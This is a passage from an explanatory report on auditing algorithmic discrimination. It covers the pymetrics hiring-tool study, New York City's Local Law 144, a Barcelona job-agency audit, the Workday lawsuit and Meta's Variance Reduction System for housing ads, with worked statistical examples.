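Bommasani and colleagues tested that conclusion on the company's records. The records covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. About 60% of applicants had not stated their ethnicity. The researchers did not try to estimate it, so their findings on ethnicity cover only the applicants who stated it.

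They used the standard of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. A disparity counts as adverse impact if it is both large and unlikely to be due to chance. It is large if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8, which gives the four-fifths rule its name. The test for chance is:

p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

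Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the combined rate. The denominator of the second formula is the typical size of a chance gap if both groups had the same rate, so z is how many times larger the observed gap is. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

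Suppose one vendor screens applicants for two jobs.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Job Y | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.86 | 1.5 |

Job X fails both parts of the test. At the combined pass rate of 42.5%, chance would typically produce a gap of about 7 percentage points, and the actual gap is 15. When the two jobs are pooled, the ratio of pass rates rises above 0.8 and the gap is no longer significant. But if Black applicants for job X had passed at the White rate, 15 more of them would have passed, and equal treatment in job Y does not help those applicants.

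Pooling results across jobs can hide even more when a tool favours different groups for different jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The average could look fair even though the tool treats the groups differently for each job.

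### The same records, position by position

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Every other group's ratio was also above 0.8, as the company had found. Bommasani and colleagues argue that this calculation misuses the federal standard, which applies to each job separately and is meant to show whether a single employer discriminates. They repeated the test for every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their ethnicity.

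| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

To limit false alarms from running hundreds of tests, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is designed to keep them to 5% of the results it flags. It ranks the tests by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. With 100 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0005, the second at most 0.001, and so on up to 0.05 for the hundredth. The method finds the last p-value that meets its limit and accepts that result and all those ranked ahead of it. Job X has a p-value of about 0.03, which would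 be significant alone, but in a set of 100 jobs it would be accepted only if the method accepted at least 64 of them. The uncorrected figures still matter because the EEOC can choose to investigate a single employer.

The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied for at least one of them. (The Stanford HAI article gives the 26% as a share of applicants, but the paper counts applications.) If pymetrics had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group in each affected position, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

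The four-fifths rule could inflate these counts because it compares each group with whichever group did best, and in a position with few applicants, some group will do best partly by luck. But this would affect Hispanic and Black applicants about equally, since the data contain similar numbers of both. After correction, only 0.8% of positions had adverse impact on Hispanic applicants, so luck probably explains little of the 10.6%.

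The missing ethnicity data are harder to allow for. The researchers expect that they undercounted, because some affected people did not state their ethnicity and many positions had too few answers to test. More than 82 positions therefore probably had adverse impact on Black applicants. But the true percentage could be higher or lower than 10.6%, because the untested positions and the people who did not answer may differ from the rest.

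### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also studied what happens to people who apply for several jobs when one vendor screens for all of them. They use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where an applicant is recommended for none of the positions. The simplest cause is a shared model. Forty-two models served positions at more than one company, and anyone who applied to two companies for positions served by the same model got the same score from both. Few applicants in the data did so. More often, different models scored an applicant by weighing the same stored game results in similar ways.

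To see whether systemic rejection happened more often than chance would predict, the researchers calculated a baseline in which every decision is independent. If an applicant applies for k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the chance of no recommendation at all is:

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If four positions each turn down 42% of applicants, the formula predicts that about 3% (0.42⁴) of people who apply for all four will get no recommendation. Among people who actually applied for four positions, 10% got none. Using each position's real selection rate, the researchers found more systemic rejection than the baseline predicted at every number of applications they examined. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got no recommendation. Most applicants (84%) applied for only one position with a pymetrics model.

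Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics data with an earlier experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The baseline accurately predicted systemic rejection in that experiment, so the researchers conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of centralised screening.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Employers who decide separately still tend to reject the same weak candidates, so some rejections of real applicants would coincide even without a shared vendor. The fictitious applicants could not show this effect because the economists had designed them to be equally appealing. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of an independent measure of applicants' quality affects their finding. Their data show that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but not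 how much of that was due to employers sharing a vendor.

People might also face repeated rejection because they apply for the wrong jobs. To test this, the researchers had pymetrics score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

Nobody applies for every job, though, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They limited each person to the models that had assessed them, plus any model that had at least one applicant in common with those. Including these extra models raised the average number available to each person from 1.23 to 145. When the researchers picked models at random from each person's list, it took 25 applications to bring the share of people with no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. A recommendation only moves an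 applicant on to a human recruiter.

### Limits of the study and the vendor's side

The study covers one vendor and one method. CV screening, including with the language models some employers use, may give different results. The researchers also did not know how well the scores predicted job performance or how employers used them. Some clients received three or five grades instead of a yes or no.

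Most importantly for the law, the researchers could not determine whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that served the employer equally well, because they did not see the alternatives the company considered. The vendor and the employers should therefore explain the results for the 82 positions. They might be able to show that the games measured something the job required.

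pymetrics does accept the EEOC standard. The disagreement is over the unit to which it applies, because the company's published analysis pooled its clients and the researchers separated the positions. The company supplied the data voluntarily, helped the researchers to understand them, and had no power to veto or edit the findings, although it could have confidential information removed. The agreement also let it begin correcting any problem before publication and have those efforts described in the paper. The paper describes none and includes no response from the company to the results by position. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider making access for researchers compulsory.

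### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. These conditions do not include a minimum impact ratio.

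The auditor must be independent and compare outcomes by at least sex and ethnicity, normally using data from the tool's past use. If the tool sorts people into categories such as "recommend" and "do not recommend", the auditor calculates impact ratios from the selection rates. If it gives a range of scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group scoring above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of this measure, argues that it can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each have 50 people above the median, but 18 of the 20 highest scorers belong to the first group. The auditor would report a perfect ratio of 1.0, but an employer who interviewed only the top 20 would select the second group at one-ninth of the first group's rate.

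The law's method would probably miss the problem in the pymetrics data. A vendor can give an auditor records from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge these records before calculating the ratios. The published audit would then show a single ratio of 0.86 for jobs X and Y combined. An employer relying on that audit might learn little about its own vacancies, because most of the data could come from other companies' applicants.

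Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate a ratio for each position, but the significance test can miss real gaps in positions with few applicants. Suppose a position has 30 White and 30 Black applicants, with true selection rates of 58% and 41%. The true ratio is about 0.7, yet the test would detect the gap only about a quarter of the time. An auditor could combine vacancies for the same job at the same employer, or wait for more applicants, as hospitals do when they pool data from several quarters. Either approach would keep the finance jobs separate from the warehouse jobs.

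### Compliance and enforcement

A 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, cited in Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (2026), found published audit reports from only 5% of 391 employers. Of those audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8. The other 95% of employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only to tools used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, 2024). Employers decide for themselves whether that describes their software, and outsiders can rarely check. The high pass rate is also hard to interpret, because an employer with a poor result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

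The audits may rely on limited data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements, demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the law's difficulties. Both work for Eticas, which sells auditing services and built software for complying with the law. Galdón-Clavell reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 public audits in 2025 and judged them incomplete as evaluations of bias.

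The city's enforcement has also been poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law in its first two years. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DiNapoli's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. In those cases, applicants who might have complained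 don't know that software screened them.

The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but those audits will still miss disparities at particular jobs if auditors keep pooling the data.

### Following applicants through a public employment agency

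An audit under Local Law 144 covers only the tool, which is one step in hiring. Galdón-Clavell, who founded Eticas, audited all seven stages of the process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches jobseekers with employers. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the requirements into filters and keywords. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial platform, which returns a set of profiles. The analyst shortlists some of them, and the employer makes the final choice.

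The data contained about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of hires, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists for different kinds of vacancy looked less equal.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
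| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Looking at successive stages also showed where women's share of candidates fell. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched with vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. A salary gap had already appeared at the matching stage, where the vacancies matched with women offered a minimum salary €1,147 a year lower on average than those matched with men. Women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors. An audit of shortlisting alone would miss this gap.

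The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records before the audit. Selection rates cannot reveal this absence because a group with no applicants has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell noticed it by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics.

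The audit could not establish what caused the disparities. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record when they did so, which keywords they chose or which profiles a search left out. The vendor did not disclose how its matching worked. The data did not include qualifications or experience, so some of the differences in shortlisting might reflect the jobs' requirements. The candidate's gender was missing from 24% of the records. The agency did not systematically collect employers' final decisions, so the near-equal hiring result is less certain than the shortlisting results. The significance tests treat each pairing as independent, although one person can appear in many of them.

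The result also depended on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, which would shrink the gap even if women's chances relative to men's stayed the same. Those relative chances seem to have improved as well, since the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9 if there were about as many women as men each year. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether practice had become fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies had changed, and recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits.

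### The Workday lawsuit

An American lawsuit may help decide whether a vendor is liable for disparities in its clients' hiring. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of recruitment software, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In May 2025 it provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law and federal disability law to proceed in June 2026, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse wider class actions. Workday argues that there is no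 evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, that employers made the decisions, and that whether it acted as their agent can only be judged job by job, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case do not record applicants' ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

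## Housing advertisements on Facebook: correcting delivery while the system runs

An audit of a hiring tool covers only people who applied. Some people never apply for a job or a flat because they never see it advertised, and on Facebook an automated system decides who sees each ad. In 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, introduced a second system that measures who is seeing each housing ad and adjusts the ad's bids while the ad is running. Unlike the hospital monitors described earlier, which only alert staff, this system makes the correction itself.

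### How neutral targeting can produce a skewed audience

Advertisers choose a target audience, but Meta decides which members of it see the ad. Each time a user scrolls to an advertising slot, Meta holds an instant auction among the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest total value wins, as Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

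The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad.

Suppose a landlord targets everyone in a city and bids $10 per click. The model predicts that 2% of men and 1.6% of women would click, so, ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 20 cents in auctions to reach men and 16 cents in auctions to reach women. If a rival ad is worth 18 cents in every auction, the landlord's ad is shown to all the men and none of the women. Real predictions and rivals vary from user to user, so the skew is less extreme, but a small difference in predicted click rates can still produce a large difference in who sees the ad. The landlord's ad will also reach fewer women if other advertisers pay more to reach them, even when the model predicts the same click rate for both sexes.

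Meta has worked to remove inputs that identify protected traits, such as sex and race, from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit ads in the United States and Canada. This does not solve the problem, because the models still learn from what people click on, and clicks can reflect older inequalities. Meta gives the example of women who show less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models in the field.

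Outside researchers demonstrated the problem by running pairs of ads with neutral targeting and comparing who saw them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) credits Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues with doing this first.

### The 2022 settlement

On 21 June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, and six days later the court approved a settlement. Under its terms, listed on the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act. It stopped using a tool for housing ads that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that describe or relate to protected traits. It also had to build what became the Variance Reduction System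 (VRS), which makes the mix of people who see a housing ad more like the mix of people who could have seen it.

The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023. The Justice Department announced that an independent reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, would check Meta's compliance and that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The targets rose in stages. Of the ads shown more than 1,000 times, 82.6% had to be within the looser limit for sex by the end of April 2023 and 91.7% by the end of December, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

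The lawsuit alleged discrimination on seven grounds, including disability, religion and family status, but the targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), published by the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi objects that this leaves out the other grounds and discrimination against combined groups such as Black women. The settlement is also limited to housing ads, as ProPublica reported. Meta volunteered to extend the system to employment and credit ads, and said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would do so later that year.

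### Measuring the gap for each ad

VRS compares two audiences for an ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The delivered audience is everyone who saw the ad. Both are measured in impressions (the number of times an ad appears on someone's screen) rather than people. If a man saw 300 ads last month and a woman saw 100, together they count as an eligible audience that is 75% male. VRS therefore allows a group that spends more time on Facebook to receive more of the housing ads.

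The settlement's measure of the gap is called variance, although it differs from the statistical term of that name. For each ad it is:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of impressions and women receive 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, or 10%. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, moving 100 from women to men would close the gap. The formula halves the sum because each impression moved changes two groups' shares.

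For ethnicity, the formula uses four groups: White, Black, Hispanic and everyone else. Because the formula measures gaps in percentage points, it is lenient when the disadvantaged group is small. The eligible audience in this example resembles the one in the simulated data Guidehouse later used for its checks.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience | 65% | 10% | 18% | 7% | |
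| Ad A | 70% | 5% | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Ad B | 75% | 0% | 18% | 7% | 10% |

The settlement uses two limits, 5% and 10%. Ad A meets the 5% limit even though Black users receive only half their eligible share of impressions, and Ad B meets the 10% limit even though no Black user sees it. An impact ratio, the measure used in hiring, would show both disparities. Relative to their eligible shares, Black users receive Ad A at less than half the rate of White users.

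The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. Meta points out that the baseline doesn't account for how interested each group is in an ad, and that showing people one opportunity can displace another they would prefer. But if a group's lack of interest results from past discrimination, adjusting for it would preserve the disparity the settlement was meant to reduce.

### Raising and lowering bids

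After an ad's first small batch of impressions, VRS counts the viewers by sex and estimated ethnicity, works out which groups have received less than their share, and starts adjusting the ad's bids. It measures again after every further batch of the same size. Meta has not published the batch size, but gives 15 impressions as an example. At that size, the system would have 1,000 chances to adjust the bids for an ad with 15,000 impressions, but only ten for an ad with 150.

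VRS must favour an underserved group without knowing which users belong to it, because Meta withholds each user's sex, age and estimated ethnicity from the system. VRS receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and the latest group measurements for the ad. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system was trained in a simulation built from records of past auctions. The simulator raised bids at random. After each batch, the model received a score that went up for impressions shown to underserved groups and down for those shown to overserved ones. From many such scores, it learned which activity summaries tend to go with a higher score. In effect, it learned to guess from people's behaviour whether they belong to an underserved group, so the correction depends on proxies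 for sex and ethnicity.

One model votes on sex and another on ethnicity, and the system raises the bid only if both vote to do so. It applies a multiplier to the advertiser's bid:

total value = advertiser's bid × multiplier + ad quality

In the landlord's case, a multiplier of 1.2 would raise the ad's value in a woman's auction from 16 cents to 19.2, enough to beat the rival's 18. The ad would still win the men's auctions. A multiplier of 0.85 in those auctions would cut its value from 20 cents to 17, so the ad would lose them.

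Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions on live ads for two weeks. The first only raised bids, while the second also lowered them when the models did not agree on a raise.

| Fall in the share of ads with variance above 10% | Sex | Estimated ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Raising bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Raising and lowering bids | 76% | 54% |

Lowering bids clearly helped, but it has two drawbacks. The system was better at taking impressions away from an ad than at winning them, because the researchers set the upward multiplier to bring a housing ad to the top of about 40% of past auctions and the downward one to send it to the bottom of about 85%. The voting rule can also work against people who belong to two groups. Suppose an ad has underserved women and overserved Black users. When a Black woman comes online, the sex model should vote to raise the bid and the ethnicity model should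 vote against raising it. Under the published rules, the second version would break this tie by lowering the bid.

Meta expected some variance to remain. The system cannot predict exactly who will log on before an ad finishes, and a major public event may suddenly change the mix of people online. Measurements arrive late, small ads end before the system can adjust many times, and a change that reduces variance for one trait can increase it for another.

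### Estimating ethnicity from surname and postcode

Facebook users state their sex, but Meta does not record their ethnicity. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live. (Official statistics are another way to measure ethnicity, as in the Dutch student grants case.) The usual form of the calculation is:

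P(group | surname, postcode) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(postcode | group)

The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group's whole population that lives in that postcode. Suppose 60% of people with the surname are White, 30% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. The postcode is home to 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans but 1 in every 100,000 people from each of the other groups. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.6 for White, 1.8 for Black and 0.1 for the rest, a total of 2.5. Dividing each by that total gives a 72% chance that the user is Black and a 24% chance that the user is White.

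Meta assigns a user to a group if the probability is at least 50%, so it counts this user as Black. If the estimate is right, this assignment will be wrong for 28% of similar people. Such errors can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose an eligible audience is half Black and half White, only 38% of impressions go to Black users, and the method puts 20% of each group in the other. The true variance is 12%. But the measured Black share of impressions is 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 42.8%, so the measured variance is 7.2% and the ad would count as within the 10% limit when it is not.

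Guidehouse found in its simulated data that the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off. It accepted the cut-off because academic, industry and regulatory literature supports it. That support makes the choice conventional but does not establish how many of Meta's users the method classifies correctly.

### Noise added for privacy

Meta also adds random noise to the counts before it uses them. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to work out any one person's estimated ethnicity by comparing totals with and without that person. In the version that Timmaraju and colleagues give as an example, the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of:

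σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Δ is 1, the most that one impression can change a count. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 10, so a count of 200 Black viewers might be reported as 190 or 210.

VRS adds fresh noise to every batch, and the errors build up. After 100 batches, the standard deviation of the error in the total is 10 × √100, or about 100, compared with 10 for a single measurement at the end. The total count grows faster than the noise, so the figures are still fairly precise for large ads, but not for small ads or small groups.

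Noise usually makes variance look larger than it is, which makes Meta's results look worse. If an ad's delivery matched its eligible audience exactly, the true variance would be zero, and any error in the counts could only raise the measured variance. Guidehouse, the reviewer, identified two exceptions. If more ads lie just above a limit than just below it, noise may move more ads into compliance than out of it. Meta also replaces negative counts with zero, which can reduce the measured variance of ads with few impressions. Guidehouse concluded that the first exception did not apply to the ads it reviewed and that the second was consistent with normal practice.

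Imana and colleagues question whether the noise is needed, because anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can already run BISG, and Meta shares the compliance data only with the reviewer. They also criticise Meta for not disclosing the batch size or ε, even to the reviewer. Guidehouse, however, states that the January 2023 agreement defines the privacy settings. Without the settings, outsiders can't tell how much of an ad's skew the noise might explain.

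### The targets and the verified results

The agreement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is within a limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the figures for late 2023 in its March edition and those for mid-2024 in its October edition.

| Ads and limit | Target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | |
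| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Estimated ethnicity, within 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated ethnicity, within 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| **More than 1,000 impressions** | | | |
| Sex, within 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated ethnicity, within 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated ethnicity, within 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

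Meta met every target in both periods, and the results on ethnicity improved, but the targets allowed some disparity to remain. For ethnicity, 19.9% of ads with at least 300 impressions could exceed the 10% limit, and 43.2% could exceed the 5% limit. In late 2023, 18.7% and 41.2% did. The targets didn't limit how skewed those ads could be. The results support the claim that Meta could reduce the disparity a good deal once it had to. This is more modest than the claim the civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman made to ProPublica when Meta and the government settled, that eliminating algorithmic bias had "never been a question of feasibility".

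Imana and colleagues also point out that coverage counts an ad with 1,000 impressions the same as one with a million, so Meta could in theory meet its targets by correcting small ads and leaving the largest ones alone. To gauge the possible effect, they examined about 33,000 American political ads, which together had 1.3 billion impressions. Leaving out a random 19% of the ads would exempt 19% of impressions, but leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 79%. The researchers don't allege that Meta neglected the largest ads. The slightly better results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions give no sign of it either, but that category is too broad to show how the very largest ads fared. To remove the doubt, they suggest setting separate targets for small and large ads.

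### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse recalculated coverage from Meta's data and got exactly the same figures as Meta for every target. Meta supplied the underlying counts already added up for each ad, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the counts themselves. Meta also proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, although the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

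Besides checking the arithmetic, Guidehouse created a simulated set of housing ads and had Meta run its process on them. Meta estimates each ad's eligible audience from a daily sample, normally of 6,000 users. Its samples had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as random ones would, but they gave slightly different coverage from the full audience. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, 61.3% were within 5% on ethnicity when Guidehouse used the full audience and 58.3% when it used Meta's samples. Sampling error, like the privacy noise, therefore tended to make Meta look worse.

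The exercise also found a fault in the live system. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, only 73.2% of samples contained as many users as Meta had requested, and about one in ten contained less than three-quarters of that number. Guidehouse was reassured that over 99.7% had at least 385 users, enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. That standard is lenient when one of the limits is itself 5%, and a full sample of 6,000 has a margin of about 1.3 points. Guidehouse also estimated how much the samples below 385 could have inflated coverage and found that Meta would still have met its targets.

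Meta's calculation leaves out impressions from users whose sex or postcode it doesn't know when it measures that trait, from people in postcodes too small for BISG, and from ads whose daily audience is too small for the privacy method. Guidehouse found that these omissions were too few to change the result. In the October report, it also added up the largest possible effects of the omissions and the undersized samples, and the total was still smaller than Meta's margin over the targets. This is good evidence that Meta complied with the agreement as written, but it does not show whether more people in the underserved groups saw housing ads, because the agreement did not require Meta to measure that.

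### Outside tests with paired ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They built their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and White voters from others and inferred race from where the ad appeared. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. Testing six ads for two traits with three audiences made 36 pairs.

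Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% for all 18 ads tested. VRS reduced it to below 10% for all 18 and below 5% for 15 of them. The variance by sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads without VRS.

These figures depend on an estimate of the eligible audience, which only Meta can measure. The researchers used the average audience of the ads that ran with VRS as their estimate, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This is partly circular, because ads will tend to be close to their own average. But the researchers also counted the people on their lists whom Meta had matched to real accounts. This group was about 43% Black and 45% male, so the estimate seems sound.

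On the same budget, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta passes the cost of compliance on to advertisers.

Their design cannot show that VRS caused all of that increase. The two versions of each ad went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other, and competition from other advertisers may have differed between those audiences. The housing label may also affect delivery in ways other than through VRS. Meta has tried to remove inputs related to protected traits from the models that deliver housing ads, and with less information those models may predict less accurately who will click. The paper does not separate this effect from that of VRS, and it does not include a reply from Meta. In 2023 Meta had written that the multipliers it planned to adjust "do not necessarily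 change how much advertisers pay", because the price also depends on rival ads and ad quality.

### Levelling down

A system can equalise two groups by levelling down, which means making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Suppose the eligible audience for an ad is half women and half men, and the ad has 600 impressions among women and 400 among men. Meta could show it 200 more times to men, move 100 impressions from women to men, or stop showing it to women after 400. All three bring the variance to zero, but the third helps nobody. The settlement accepts any of them because it does not require Meta to maintain the total number of impressions.

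Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the hair product ad, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad with VRS than without it. In a fifth, one group lost a substantial number of viewers without a corresponding gain in the other. This was a small test on one ad, but the result is what one would expect if VRS can lower an ad in the auction more easily than raise it.

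Counting impressions instead of people makes the problem harder to see. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has a variance of zero. Imana and colleagues, like Ebadolahi, want the measure to count the different people reached. The researchers would also require that a correction not reduce an ad's total impressions. Together, these rules would prevent most levelling down, although either Meta or the advertiser would have to pay for the extra impressions.

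### Splitting the budget instead

To find out whether the extra cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the large majority of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people at a lower cost per person. This held for Black, White, male and female users. The method is also easy for advertisers to understand, whereas Meta does not tell them how VRS has changed their bids.

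The researchers offer budget-splitting as evidence that a better method exists, not as a finished replacement. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Housing advertisers could not split their budgets this way themselves, because Meta bars them from targeting by sex or race. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta split the budgets for them, using the same ethnicity estimates as VRS. But VRS uses those estimates only as group totals. To split a budget, Meta would have to sort individual users by estimated ethnicity, which it designed its system to avoid. The experiment used voters' recorded race, so errors in BISG estimates would probably weaken the result too.

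### Ads without a court-ordered target

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, Guidehouse, the latest revised in December 2024. That report covers delivery only up to August 2024, so it cannot show whether Meta kept meeting the targets during the last 22 months of oversight, or what Meta did with the system afterwards.

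Employment and credit ads give some indication of how the system works without a court-enforced target. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad to three audiences under different labels. With the housing label, 43–44% of impressions went to Black users, close to their estimated 42% share of the eligible audience. With the employment or credit label, the share was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% for the ad with no label. The variance for those two labels stayed above 10%, the looser of the two limits for housing. Meta applies VRS to all three categories but has promised specific results only for housing. The researchers recommend that Meta publish its targets for the other two.

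## Police face searches in the United Kingdom: thresholds and human checks

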